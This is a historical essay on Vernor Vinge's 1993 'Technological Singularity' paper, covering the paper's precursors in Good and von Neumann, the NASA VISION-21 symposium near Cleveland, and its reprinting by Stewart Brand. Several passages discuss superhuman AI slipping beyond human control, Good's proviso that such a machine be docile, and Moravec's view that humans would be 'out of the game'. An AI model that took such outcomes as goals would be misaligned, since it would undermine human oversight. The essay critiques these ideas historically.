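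Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote an afterword to *True Names*. Josić, of the University of Houston, quotes Minsky's warning that the ultimate risk comes when people design programs "to make themselves grow increasingly powerful". Good had described nearly the same runaway process.

### Pittsburgh, 1982, and the word "singularity"

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held its second national conference on 18–20 August 1982 at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh. Vinge sat on a panel there with Minsky and the science fiction writers Robert Sheckley and James Hogan. He said during the panel that human-level AI would shake the world, but that whatever followed superhuman AI would be fundamentally unintelligible to us. His fullest account of the panel is in Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*.

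Vinge liked to explain the difference by imagining a time machine. If you brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, he would understand it within a day or two and probably enjoy himself, but nobody could explain our world to a goldfish. Vinge thought he had probably noticed the resemblance to a black hole, which lets out only a few kinds of information, while he was speaking. He believed that the idea of superhuman AI went back at least to the 1950s and that he had added only the term.

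Vinge gave these accounts at least nineteen years after the event, so they are weaker evidence than a transcript would be. But they agree on the year, and he named Carnegie Mellon in both 2003 and 2008.

Hans Moravec objected to the word almost at once. In an interview published after Vinge's death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge says that he first met Moravec, later a fellow speaker in Ohio, at this conference. Moravec agreed with everything except the term. He said that people who took part in the transition would find it smooth and quite clear, and added, "I intend to ride that curve."

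Moravec's objection is good because intelligibility depends on who is trying to understand. Vinge more or less granted this in 2008, when he said his claim might be moot if people became smarter along the way. The remaining claim is that the later world would be unintelligible to people who stay as they are, including everyone who tries to describe it beforehand.

The conference was in Pennsylvania, but the association that ran it had strong ties to California. Its conference chair worked for Fairchild, the company where Gordon Moore had made his observation about transistors. Five of the seventeen program committee members worked at Californian institutions, four of them in the Bay Area. Two years later AAAI (1984) gave its address as Menlo Park, next to Stanford. But the other twelve committee members worked elsewhere, and the association's president for 1981–82 was Minsky. One would expect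 roughly this mix in a national body when its field has large laboratories on both coasts, and it is little evidence of where a panellist got his ideas.

### *Omni*, 1983

Vinge first used the word "singularity" in print in a 711-word opinion column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. According to the SF Encyclopedia, *Omni* was an illustrated popular-science magazine, published in New York, that Bob Guccione had founded as a sister to *Penthouse*. Sheckley may have connected Vinge with the magazine, since Emory University lists him as one of its editors for March 1980, but Vinge doesn't mention this when discussing the panel.

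The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* reprints the main passage. Vinge writes that we will soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that human history will then have reached "a kind of singularity", which he compares to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He says the world will pass far beyond our understanding. He thought this problem already troubled science fiction writers, because a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between for readers to follow it. The dictionary's contributors have found no earlier example of the word in this sense, and they are still asking for one.

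The comparison with a black hole can mean two different things. It can refer to the centre, where, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, theory predicts that gravity approaches infinity. An equation that does this no longer gives useful results, so our models fail there. The comparison can also refer to the event horizon, a boundary further out that no signal from inside can cross, which hides the interior even if the physics there is orderly.

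In *Omni*, Vinge compared the singularity to the centre of a black hole, but his remark about how little information escapes fits the event horizon better. The 1993 essay includes both ideas. Vinge writes that "our models must be discarded", which fits the centre, and that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", which fits the horizon. Moravec's reply answers the image of the wall, because someone who goes through it can see the other side, but it does not help people who want to plan now with models that are about to fail.

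### *Marooned in Realtime*, 1986

*Marooned in Realtime* was one of Vinge's answers to the problem he had described in *Omni*. *Analog* serialised the novel from May to August 1986, and Baen Books published a paperback the same year (Vinge 1993, *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge*). The characters travel into the future inside fields that stop time, so they skip the years in which the rest of humanity disappears. The novel strongly suggests that a Singularity took place, but the travellers can't be sure.

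Vinge's earlier stories followed characters whose minds were growing. This one follows the people left behind on an empty planet, who can only theorize about what happened. Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, read it.

Other writers had begun to use the word by then, though not quite as Vinge did. The Historical Dictionary quotes a story by Marc Stiegler in *Analog* for April 1989, in which a character credits the Singularity to "Vernor and Vinge" (the dictionary marks the slip). The character says it will happen when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us. This definition leaves out superhuman minds and is much closer to an older idea that Vinge would take care to distinguish from his own.

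### Von Neumann's remark

The older idea comes from John von Neumann, who worked at the Institute for Advanced Study and died in 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, published a long tribute to him in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in May 1958. Vinge quotes one sentence from it, in which Ulam paraphrases a conversation with von Neumann about how technology and the human way of life were changing ever faster. These changes made it seem that humanity was nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

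Vinge comments that von Neumann seems to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity and thinks that without it we would get only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbs. In the interview with Orban, he went further and said that progress too fast for people to understand probably wouldn't happen without minds smarter than ours.

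One can sensibly argue that people limit the pace of invention as long as they make all the inventions, because somebody has to understand each one. But nobody has to understand all of them. A million specialists could each follow their own small field while technology as a whole became incomprehensible to every one of them, and von Neumann's singularity would then have arrived without a superhuman mind. So a person could reasonably expect von Neumann's singularity without expecting superhuman intelligence, or the reverse.

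### Good's paper

I. J. Good worked in England, at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, when Academic Press published his "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. The argument that Vinge quotes from it has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
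3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

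The second step follows from the definition, which is why the argument feels so strong: a machine that is better than everyone at everything must be better than engineers at engineering. The third step doesn't follow from the definition, because improvements may get harder to find. Good says "unquestionably" but gives no argument for this step, and neither does Vinge, who says that Good "captured the essence of the runaway".

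Vinge complains that Good did not pursue the most disturbing consequences. Vinge writes that a machine of this kind would not be our tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. This is a little unfair, since Good plainly saw that control might be a problem. But Good's proviso is strange because it relies on the machine to explain how to control it, and a machine that would answer honestly is already largely under human control.

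In the passage Vinge quotes, Good describes a process that starts with a machine, while Vinge also allows for networks, improved brains and people joined to computers. Vinge's forecast is also later, since the period he gives begins four years after Good's ended in 2000.

Vinge kept one hopeful idea of Good's, which he calls the Meta-Golden Rule and paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Most of Vinge's friends didn't believe in it, because it is hard to say what the stronger party gains. A superhuman mind might be kind to us in the hope that a still greater mind will be kind to it, but the greater mind may never exist, and if it does, it may not care how the lesser one behaved. Vinge thought that if we could follow the rule ourselves, we might learn something about how plausible such kindness is in general.

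The essay's citations of von Neumann and Good look more like a list of precursors that Vinge compiled afterwards than a record of what he had read when he formed the idea. He told *Locus* in 2001, in a passage that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints, that he "tried to look at precursors" when he wrote the NASA essay, ten years after the panel in Pittsburgh. He also told Blaschke that he had "discovered" that Good had written such a paper. He must have known something about Good earlier, though, because he remembered hearing about the Meta-Golden Rule sometime in the 1960s.

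Vinge told Blaschke that the idea kept turning up because people who think about technical progress run into the problem "for the most part independently". If he was right, the idea has no single place of origin, so the strong Californian claim is wrong, and so would be a claim for Oxford or Princeton.

### The thirty sources

The copy of the essay on Vinge's university pages ends with thirty numbered sources. (Another copy, Vinge (1993), in *The Singularity*, has citations that run to 31.) They fall into these kinds:

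- nine works of fiction, two of them by Vinge
- nine non-fiction books, on subjects from nanotechnology to the origin of life
- eight scholarly papers, book chapters and reports, including Good's paper and Ulam's tribute
- two private communications
- Vinge's column in *Omni*
- one entry for the Meta-Golden Rule, which is really a plea for help, because Vinge could not find where Good had published it

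Vinge drew several of the essay's ideas and examples from science fiction. He writes that laws against thinking machines would fail, and takes his example of such a law from Frank Herbert's *Dune*. His picture of changes that take only hours comes from Greg Bear's "Blood Music", in which biology, not computers, causes the changes. He took the idea that an immortal mind would end up like a repeating tape from Larry Niven's "The Ethics of Madness". Vinge later told Lightspeed that the story's immortal is frightening by the last 100,000 years or so. He also refers to Michael Swanwick's *Vacuum Flowers* for the idea that an internet that wakes up along with all mankind could be a nightmare.

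These stories can show that somebody had thought of a possibility, but not that it is likely. Vinge mostly respects the difference. His evidence is weaker when he writes that recognition of the coming cataclysm spread "through the '60s and '70s and '80s". He cites four works to support this, none of them from the 1970s and two of them his own. The other two are "Blood Music" and a novel by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, first published in Stockholm in 1966.

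Vinge drew on the biology books for an evolutionary precedent for intelligence amplification. A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to something more primitive that grew as crystals, and Lynn Margulis had argued that partnership between organisms is the great driving force of evolution. Vinge calls the precedent conjectural, which is fair. Even if both ideas were right, they would show only that new kinds of life can grow out of old ones, and people might still find it easier to build a mind from scratch.

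### Where the sources came from

None of the publishers on Vinge's list was based in California. Most were in New York, as was *Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine* (1984), which had its editorial office on Lexington Avenue and later serialised *Vacuum Flowers*. Berkley Books, which appears twice, was also in New York and had no connection to the city of Berkeley. But American publishing had long been concentrated in New York, and a writer in San Francisco would have sent manuscripts there too, so the authors' addresses are better evidence than the publishers'.

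The authors were widely scattered. Moravec worked in Pittsburgh, Minsky at MIT, Roger Penrose at Oxford and the physicist Freeman Dyson in Princeton. The Californians, who did not all belong to one group, included Vinge himself, Anderson, Niven in Los Angeles, and Gregory Kovacs, a Stanford engineer. Vinge cites Kovacs's work on electrodes for damaged nerves as an early step towards connecting people to computers.

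Two others, the philosopher John Searle and the biologist Gunther Stent, worked at the University of California, Berkeley. Vinge cites both where he asks whether the Singularity might never come. That they worked a few miles from the centre of California's technology culture suggests that Vinge did not simply adopt its beliefs.

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), Searle imagines a man in a room who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. His answers look fluent to people outside, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Vinge lists a reprint of the paper and recommends it for the "excellent critique" printed with it.

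Vinge concedes too much when he writes that if Searle is right we might never see a Singularity. The man in Searle's Chinese room gives all the right answers without understanding Chinese. A machine that designed better machines without understanding them would still start a runaway increase in intelligence. Searle's argument is also about programs, so it doesn't apply to intelligence amplification, in which a person who already understands things is connected to a computer.

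Vinge takes the idea that progress will end from Stent's book *The Coming of the Golden Age*, but Stent was not really an opponent. Vinge points out that Stent himself, on page 137, names the development of transhuman intelligence as something that would be enough to break his projections. So one Berkeley philosopher doubted that programs could think, while Stent, a Berkeley biologist, had allowed for the event Vinge expected. This is too little evidence to call Berkeley a centre of scepticism.

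### The workshop and the people Vinge thanked

The essay's most useful discussion of hardware comes from an August 1992 workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a computer maker in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A majority at the workshop accepted Moravec's estimate, but Vinge's listed source is a personal communication from Kurt Thearling, so readers cannot check how many people were in that majority or who they were. Vinge also praises Karl Sims's work at the company on computer-generated art as an example of partnership between people and machines.

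Vinge ends the essay by thanking John Carroll, his colleague at San Diego State, and Howard Davidson of Sun Microsystems, a Silicon Valley computer manufacturer, for discussing the draft with him. His discussion with Davidson is the clearest link between the essay and the Bay Area before it reached Sausalito.

Vinge does not say what either man contributed, and he does not name the informal reviewer who warned him about a sinister elite. That warning is one of the essay's sharpest doubts about joining people to computers, and it may have come from Davidson, who worked for a Silicon Valley computer company.

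## The NASA symposium in Ohio, March 1993

Vinge gave his talk on 30 March 1993, the first day of a two-day symposium at the Holiday Inn in Westlake, a suburb of Cleveland. NASA's catalogue record lists the venue as the Lewis Research Center, which seems to be a mistake. The foreword to the proceedings places the symposium at the hotel, and so does *Announcement and CFP : Vision-21 Symposium* (Schilling, 1992), which Schilling posted in November 1992 on Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups.

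Lewis was NASA's laboratory for engines, rockets and power systems, so it was an odd sponsor for a talk on the end of the human era. The few people there who invited Vinge had no mandate to plan NASA's future.

### VISION-21 and the S-curve

Marc Millis, who worked at Lewis, explained in the proceedings why he and his colleagues had formed VISION-21. He based his argument on the S-curve, a chart he adapted from Richard Foster's 1986 book on innovation. The chart plots a technology's progress against the effort put into it. At first, effort produces very little. After a breakthrough, progress is rapid as engineers build one version after another. Eventually the technology approaches its physical limits, and further effort achieves almost nothing. Going beyond those limits requires starting a new curve with a different technology, as when steamships replaced sailing ships.

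Millis pointed out that organisations find it hardest to consider alternatives when they most need them, at the top of the curve. By then everyone is an expert in the old technology and the alternatives lie outside their expertise, so new technologies often come from outsiders. He concluded that a laboratory that doesn't want to become obsolete needs somewhere for its staff to discuss half-formed ideas, and that informal groups of volunteers could provide this better than formal committees, which want firm information before they approve anything.

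All of Millis's examples are technologies that succeeded. Jets replaced propellers on many aircraft, but plenty of other proposed replacements must have failed, and the S-curve can't be used to predict which ones will succeed. This matters less for a volunteer group than for a large program, because volunteers cost little. Millis also admitted that nobody could yet trace a breakthrough to the group's work.

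VISION-21 ran small forums inside the laboratory and gave the audience a worksheet. Listeners wrote down what was positive about an idea, then what was interesting, then what was negative, and finally any suggestions. This is a sensible way to protect a new idea from people who dismiss everything, but a poor test of whether the idea is true. Millis asked people at the symposium to listen in much the same spirit, as pioneers looking for opportunities rather than masters "searching for things to fix".

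The S-curve is also relevant to Vinge's forecast, which relied on decades of steady improvement in computer hardware. If Millis was right, improvement in any one technology eventually stops. The usual defence is that successive S-curves, each starting as the last one flattens, can add up to a fairly steady rise. Computers had already gone from vacuum tubes to transistors, an example Millis used. But the rise continues only if somebody finds the next technology in time, which the S-curve does not guarantee.

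Geoffrey Landis, the symposium's technical chairman, wrote that "visionaries are an endangered species." He complained that researchers were under pressure to get a product to market within three years or face cancellation. He agreed that near-term products were important, but said somebody also had to think beyond the next generation.

The group had held one earlier symposium, "Space Travel for the Next Millennium", in April 1990, and Landis edited the proceedings. One speaker, Sercel, speculated in *Industrializing the Near-Earth Asteroids* (1990) about human activity in space in the second half of the twenty-first century. Sercel was from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Pasadena, so VISION-21 had already included a speaker from California, though from the state's aerospace laboratories and not its computer industry.

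The group shared its name with NASA's strategic plan, which the agency's administrator, Richard Truly, presented as "Vision 21" and called its roadmap to the future. Someone who finds Vinge's essay under the heading "Vision-21" could easily mistake it for official planning.

### Why they asked Vinge

The organisers were advertising Vinge as a speaker by 11 November 1992. In the announcement, Schilling introduced him as a mathematician and science fiction writer and named *True Names* and *A Fire Upon the Deep*, but did not mention the Singularity. The symposium's stated theme was how to apply cyberspace and virtual reality to space propulsion, power and communication, though the organisers also wanted to cover science and engineering throughout the next millennium.

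*True Names* is set in a shared virtual world, so Vinge was an obvious choice for a meeting about cyberspace. The organisers may well have invited him for that reason, but his essay was about superhuman intelligence. Anyone who had read *A Fire Upon the Deep*, however, knew he was likely to choose that subject.

The foreword gives a different reason, that keynote speakers had to have made major contributions in two fields. The other three also met this requirement. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, had also been among the first to propose several uses of long tethers for moving things in orbit. Carol Stoker, of NASA's Ames Research Center, worked on both remotely operated robots and Mars. Myron Krueger, who ran a Connecticut company called Artificial Reality, worked on both the art and the science of virtual reality.

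The two-field rule fits these four well, but the organisers may have come up with it after choosing them. Schilling's list in November included Richard Voss, an IBM researcher known for practical uses of fractal geometry, but not Krueger. Chen (1992) advertised the meeting to a newsgroup on virtual worlds on 31 December, in *CONF*. By then Voss was off the list and Krueger was on it, and Chen had added "Virtual Reality" to the symposium's title. Places were limited and cost $120, or $175 after the middle of February.

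Two of the four keynote speakers worked in California, Vinge in San Diego and Stoker at Moffett Field, in Silicon Valley. The proceedings also include featured papers by two Lewis employees, Jay Horowitz and Lester Nichols. John Dalton, of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, spoke at the banquet about information systems for research on global change but did not submit a paper.

Stoker's talk offered an alternative to Vinge's future. She wanted to explore Mars by telepresence, in which a person sees through a distant robot's cameras and steers it with natural movements of the head and body. Her team had tried this in 1992 with an underwater vehicle in an ice-covered Antarctic lake. She presented telepresence as an alternative to artificial intelligence, because a human does the thinking and the machine needs much less automation. Signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so she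 proposed that explorers at a base on Mars do the detailed work while people on Earth control the slower stages.

Krueger was more cautious about virtual reality, his own field, than his audience was. According to the notes from his workshop, the technology had changed very little in eight years and had no real business applications. Many people in the room had not realised that the well-publicised uses were laboratory exercises.

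### Who was in the audience

The attendee list that NASA printed at the end of the proceedings has 75 names. They break down as follows:

| Employer or address | People |
|---|---|
| NASA Lewis staff | 35 |
| Contractors in the Cleveland area | 11 |
| Others in Ohio | 9 |
| California | 7 |
| Elsewhere in the United States, and Canada | 13 |

Of the 75 people, 55 (73 per cent) gave Ohio addresses, and about three-fifths worked for NASA Lewis or a local contractor. Californians made up 9 per cent, including Vinge and Stoker, who were there to speak.

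Three of the seven Californians worked at NASA laboratories. Stoker was at Ames, and Barbara Holder and Donald Sweetnam were at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Harry Wykes came from Manhattan Beach, near Los Angeles, with a design for space habitats that could each house 12,000 people. Vinge came from San Diego. The other two were Gerald Nordley, a writer from Sunnyvale, and Ben Delaney of *CyberEdge Journal*, whose office was in Sausalito. Stoker, Nordley and Delaney were the only people from the Bay Area.

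Vinge's essay reached *Whole Earth Review* through a separate invitation from Stewart Brand. The magazine was also based in Sausalito, but nothing in the proceedings connects Delaney with it.

The list omits Dalton, who gave the banquet speech, and Sheila Bailey, the symposium's general chairman. It also omits Mike Binder, whom a note taker recorded at the workshop on space propulsion, and Nancy Amman and Mary Kovach, who had jobs at other workshops. Bailey and Binder worked at Lewis, and Dalton's center was in Maryland. Even if Amman and Kovach had both been Californians, Californians would have made up only 9 of 80 people, or 11 per cent.

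A meeting near Cleveland was likely to attract local people, especially when their employer was sponsoring it, so the count does not show that Ohio engineers were unusually interested in superhuman machines. It does show that the essay's first audience was not Californian. Most of them came because colleagues had organised a conference nearby, not because the essay was fashionable in Silicon Valley.

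### The science fiction writers

The symposium's technical chairman was Geoffrey Landis, a science fiction writer who worked for Sverdrup Technology, a contractor at NASA's Lewis Research Center. The Planetary Society's short profile, *Geoffrey Landis*, lists "Science Fiction Author" before "Scientist, and Engineer".

Landis had colleagues in Cleveland who also wrote fiction. In *Portrait of a Writing Workshop*, Davis (2006) describes the Cajun Sushi Hamsters, a local science fiction workshop that Mary Turzillo had started about twenty years earlier. Davis counts Landis's Nebula Award for "Ripples in the Dirac Sea" among the workshop's successes.

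At least one other science fiction writer attended, and probably three. Nordley appears in the propulsion workshop's notes only as "Writer", and he contributed a paper on a propulsion concept. Charles Oberndorf and Astrid Julian share their names with published science fiction writers from the area. Both gave home addresses in the Cleveland suburbs and no employer, and the list does not include their occupations. A separate note records a writer from Ontario at Stoker's workshop on Mars, but not what he or she wrote.

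Only four or five of the 75 people were writers, but one of them, Landis, helped choose the program. He and Vinge wrote in the same genre, which may explain the invitation more simply than any interest in superintelligence at NASA headquarters would. This is a guess, because no document in the proceedings shows who suggested Vinge.

The proceedings open with a short poem signed "GL 1993", presumably by Landis, an engineer from Cleveland. In it, robots go ahead of us to explore the universe, while we, "of carbon and of silicon", evolve toward what we choose to be. A federal report thus opened with the merging of people and machines. Landis may have got the idea from Moravec or from Vinge's fiction. He did not need to live near San Francisco to do so, since science fiction magazines and novels reached readers all over the country.

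### What people said at the workshops

Vinge's workshop was on the same day as his talk. Tim Sarver-Verhey of NASA Lewis took the notes, which are only a few paragraphs long. The heading in the proceedings lists Vinge's employer as the University of California in San Diego, where he had studied but did not teach.

Rob Fisher, a sculptor at Carnegie Mellon who designed large works with the help of computers, began by describing these works as an example of the partnership between people and machines that Vinge had recommended. He distinguished this partnership from the more routine use of computers in commercial art. Vinge agreed and described similar work by others.

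Sarver-Verhey and his Lewis colleague Peter Michaels then brought up the internet, which they saw as a sign of how much people already depended on computers. The group discussed whether society might split between those with good access to information and everyone else. Universities, government and industry increasingly relied on networks, while the general public had much less access. Vinge and Michaels replied that the public's access and influence were growing, and gave the Cleveland Freenet, a community network, as an example.

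Nobody in Sarver-Verhey's notes asks about extinction or how to control a superhuman machine, either because the subject didn't come up or because he left it out. The discussion he recorded concerns the parts of the essay closest to everyday work, and the example of the internet's future came from Cleveland.

Moravec's workshop the next day, "Pigs in Cyberspace", went much further. The proceedings include his full text, which starts with a person wearing a harness that controls everything they sense. The person spends more and more time in robot bodies or simulated worlds. As the person's brain ages, engineers replace it bit by bit with electronics, until the mind is a pattern that can move from one machine to another.

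Moravec did not think this would save humanity. The transferred mind would have to trade its work for memory and computing time among artificial minds. It would still carry a simulated body and the machinery for interpreting sights and sounds, so it would be like someone in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To keep up, it would first drop the body, then the senses, and finally its old ways of thinking. Moravec thought the result might be wonderfully clear-headed but could no longer count as human.

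He estimated how much room there would be by supposing that a human mind fits in 10¹⁵ bits, and that a body and its surroundings take a thousand times as much, or 10¹⁸ bits. A city of a million people would then need 10²⁴ bits. The solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms, so at one bit for every hundred atoms it could store 10⁵⁴ bits, enough for 10³⁰ cities. Even if each city needed a million times more storage, there would still be room for 10²⁴ of them, more than his figure of 10²² for the stars in the visible universe.

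Moravec's conclusion depends on the idea that every mind must compete to survive, and that idea, rather than storage, is the weak point. If transferred humans owned enough memory and computing time to live on, they could keep their simulated bodies and be as inefficient as they liked.

Millis's notes on the discussion are the best surviving evidence of how this audience reacted to such ideas. He recorded that people freely challenged Moravec's assumptions. They asked whether a mind beyond our comprehension would keep the competitive instincts of animals, and why something practically immortal would need a survival instinct. Somebody suggested that a vast collective mind might turn into a bureaucracy, with so many layers of communication that it lost sight of its purpose. Others wondered whether the machines might become addicted to pleasures they could produce at will, which would make them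 harmless.

The comparison with bureaucracy is the most useful of these objections, because it applies to Vinge's runaway progress as well as to Moravec's cyberspace. Adding parts to a mind, or members to a team, creates more coordination work, so each increase in size might add less intelligence than the last. A superhuman designer might find a better way to organise the parts, but nobody could assume that it would.

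Millis also noted that Vinge, in his talk the day before, had called the moment when machines overtake their creators a "Technological Singularity". Millis gave the predicted date as 2030 to 2050, although Vinge had said he would be surprised if it came after 2030.

### The panel

Landis chose the panel's questions from those participants had written down. Several were about virtual reality, and the panel turned to the future of humanity only when he asked what purpose computers would have once they were smarter than people and could be made in factories.

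Moravec answered that they would compete against each other. Vinge pointed out that Moravec had not said they would compete against us, and Moravec replied, "No, we are out of the game."

He then described companies that automate themselves gradually, from the factory floor to the president's office, until no people work in them. Their taxes support humanity, which has in effect retired. At first the companies compete for people's money, because they need it to buy land and raw materials. Later they move into space, where dealings with humans become a tiny part of what they do.

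Nothing obvious would guarantee this comfortable retirement. Companies pay taxes today because governments can force them to. Moravec did not explain how people would collect taxes from companies that were much cleverer than any government and had moved to the asteroids.

Vinge also thought that the first successful robots would probably be competitive, but he added that they need not compete the way animals do. Bacteria can exchange genetic material, so a useful change can spread among existing bacteria as well as from parent to offspring. Machines that shared their successes this way would have more in common with one another than rival animals do. That might make them gentler with each other, but it would do little for humans, who could not join the exchange.

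Moravec also gave some evidence for Vinge's claim that people could build a mind without understanding it. In the 1970s, he said, programmers wrote computer vision programs by hand and adjusted a few settings until they worked. Processing one scene took an hour. By 1993, computers were about a hundred times more powerful, and the best programs had several thousand settings, which a second program adjusted automatically for the best performance. Nobody had to know why a particular combination worked. This was a real trend in robotics, and it supported Vinge's claim better than his own comparison with raising children did.

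The panel had more trouble defining greater intelligence. Moravec thought that a mind like ours but faster, with more memory, would be smarter because it could solve larger problems in the time available. Landis objected that people admire Einstein for discovering relativity, not for how quickly he did it, and would have been impressed even if it had taken him fifty years.

A member of the audience pressed the point, saying that the first adding machine was faster than any person at one task, but that we may be no more able to recognise a truly different intelligence than a rose bush is to understand the deer eating it. This is close to Vinge's distinction between a faster mind and a mind of a higher kind, but the transcript has no comment from him. Moravec answered that any practical test would do, such as chess or success in business. He was right that people could notice they were losing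 without understanding why, though they might not notice until quite late.

Landis asked how to overcome barriers to new technology and get from where we are to where we want to be. Krueger and Moravec then discussed research funding for some time. Near the end, Stoker raised the most important objection by asking where people did want to be. If machines were going to put us out of business in fifty years, she said, "is that where we want to be?"

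Krueger replied that people would always invent things to do. He added that there was a competition to get to the place Stoker didn't want to go, and began to say what would happen to those who did not get there first. He was evidently about to make Vinge's argument that nobody can risk staying out of the race, but Stoker interrupted and said that humans and machines were on a collision course.

The others reassured her about leisure. Krueger thought that people would not mind losing to intelligent machines any more than they had minded losing to calculators. Moravec suggested that robots would let people live much as hunter-gatherers did, off the land, in tribes of about 200. Stoker asked whether hunter-gatherers had really had much free time, and then what people would do with an infinite amount of it. Moravec said that the machines would become part of the landscape.

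She had asked whether people should want such machines, but the replies only addressed how people might pass the time once they had them. The people who replied also assumed that the machines would go on providing for us. Vinge, who had written that the physical extinction of humanity was possible, did not speak during this exchange. For the last question, Landis asked which technological advance each panellist would like to have right now, and Vinge wished for cheap transport to low Earth orbit.

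Stoker, the only panellist who worked in Silicon Valley, doubted that people should want this future. Moravec, who was the most relaxed about human obsolescence and imagined the future as a contest between companies, worked in Pittsburgh. This does not fit the Californian origin claim, but four people are far too few to support a claim about regions.

### What "a NASA paper" means

People sometimes call Vinge's essay a NASA paper, which is true in the sense that NASA paid for the meeting, allowed its staff to organise it and printed the text. Lewis's Aerospace Technology Directorate sponsored the symposium under the auspices of an office at NASA headquarters. Millis told the engineers present that they could indulge in a pioneering spirit during this part of their workday.

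The foreword to the proceedings describes the purpose as the exchange of speculative, far-term ideas, so publishing Vinge's essay there did not make it NASA policy. The same volume contains Scott Galloway's proposal to organise for the eventual colonisation of the Milky Way, and its inclusion did not commit NASA to that goal either. The documentation page lists Landis, a contractor's employee, as the person responsible for the volume.

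The volume contains no sign that referees examined Vinge's paper. Schilling had asked people who wanted to present posters for abstracts detailed enough to assess, and said the organisers would publish selected papers. But Vinge was an invited speaker, and the foreword says the papers of all the invited speakers went into a separate section. Vinge mentions informal reviewers and thanks two people for discussing a draft, but this is not peer review.

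NASA's publication rules suggest the same thing. An early NASA guide treated Conference Publications as one of six series. *NPR 2200.2D*, a much later set of NASA requirements, defines the series as collected papers from meetings NASA sponsored or cosponsored. It compares a different series, Technical Publications, to peer-reviewed work. According to a table of review requirements on NASA's website in 2008, a committee of peers or an expert reviewed a Technical Publication, while a Conference Publication needed only a review by technical management. The later rules can't prove what happened in 1993, but they give no reason to think that Vinge's paper was reviewed more strictly than the volume suggests.

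A good peer reviewer might have asked Vinge to explain his dates and defend his claim that a ban would fail, but could not have checked whether his forecast for the next thirty years was right.

The catalogue record is also confusing because it labels the whole volume a work of the US government, a term that normally refers to what federal employees write as part of their jobs. Vinge taught at a state university in California and was not a NASA employee, but the record doesn't distinguish his essay from papers by Lewis staff.

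On his university web page, Vinge lists the essay as a presentation at the symposium. *The Singularity and Schools*, by the blogger Socrates (2012), quotes an interview in which Vinge called it "my 1993 essay that I gave at a NASA meeting".

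## The printing in Whole Earth Review, Winter 1993

In a short introduction to the magazine version, Stewart Brand, who had founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, explains how Vinge came to contribute the essay. He writes that the idea of a technological singularity had "haunted" him since he first read of it in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). When he was guest-editing an issue of *Whole Earth Review*, which was based in Sausalito, he invited Vinge to write about his current views on the subject. Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on it at VISION-21, and he later revised the paper and sent it to Brand.

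Brand's issue, no. 79, is dated 12 June 1993. That was only about ten weeks after Vinge spoke in Ohio on 30 March, and the printer needed some of that time. The essay came out in no. 81 that winter, having missed both Brand's issue and the autumn one. Brand says only that Vinge revised it "in due course".

It's unlikely that either invitation led to the other. The Ohio engineers were already advertising Vinge as a speaker in November 1992, and Brand, by his own account, learned of the paper from Vinge's reply. Brand could have seen the announcements on Usenet, but the idea had already been on his mind for years, and his interest in it came from the fiction rather than from NASA.

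The people in Ohio also knew Vinge as a novelist. Brand got the idea from *Marooned in Realtime*, an ordinary paperback that was just as available to readers in Cleveland.

Brand's invitation partly supports the weaker form of the Californian origin claim, because a prominent Californian editor wanted to put the Singularity in front of his readers before he knew that NASA had sponsored a talk on it. It doesn't support the strong form, because Brand had found the idea in someone else's book, and Vinge had written the article he received for a meeting near Cleveland. Vinge might still have written something for Brand without that meeting, but it would have been a different essay.

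### What Brand made of the idea

Brand wrote that "the acceleration of technology-acceleration" was already distorting human institutions and expectations, whether or not we were approaching a metaphorical event horizon. He did not endorse Vinge's forecast, and his own claim is much easier to accept. A legislature can fall behind new technology, or a company can put off buying equipment because something better is due next year, without any machine ever becoming intelligent.

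Brand's introduction does not mention superhuman intelligence. Someone who read only the introduction would think the Singularity was technical change so fast that everything becomes unrecognizable, which is roughly what von Neumann had in mind. The magazine's readers met this looser idea before they reached Vinge's correction in the essay.

The idea of an event horizon fits the novel that haunted Brand, because its travellers never learn for certain where everyone went. Brand seems to have cared more about this mystery than about how anyone might build a superhuman mind.

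Brand told readers that Vinge specialised in distributed computing and computer architecture. He wrote that people often mentioned "True Names", along with John Brunner's *Shockwave Rider* and William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, as an inspiration to online pioneers. He could think of no other technical paper with so many references to science fiction, and he approved of them. The essay has no equations or experiments, so "technical paper" is a generous description. The phrase came just after NASA's name and gave the essay more scientific authority than the organisers in Ohio had claimed for it, since they had asked for speculative ideas.

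### From the Catalog to the Review

Brand gave a short history of the magazine in his editorial for the summer 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*. He started the *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968 as a twice-yearly periodical that recommended do-it-yourself books, magazines and gear, with the aim of providing "access to tools". He soon added a supplement that came out every two months and began to print articles as well as reviews. *The Last Whole Earth Catalog* won a National Book Award in 1972, and one of the judges quit, complaining that it wasn't a book.

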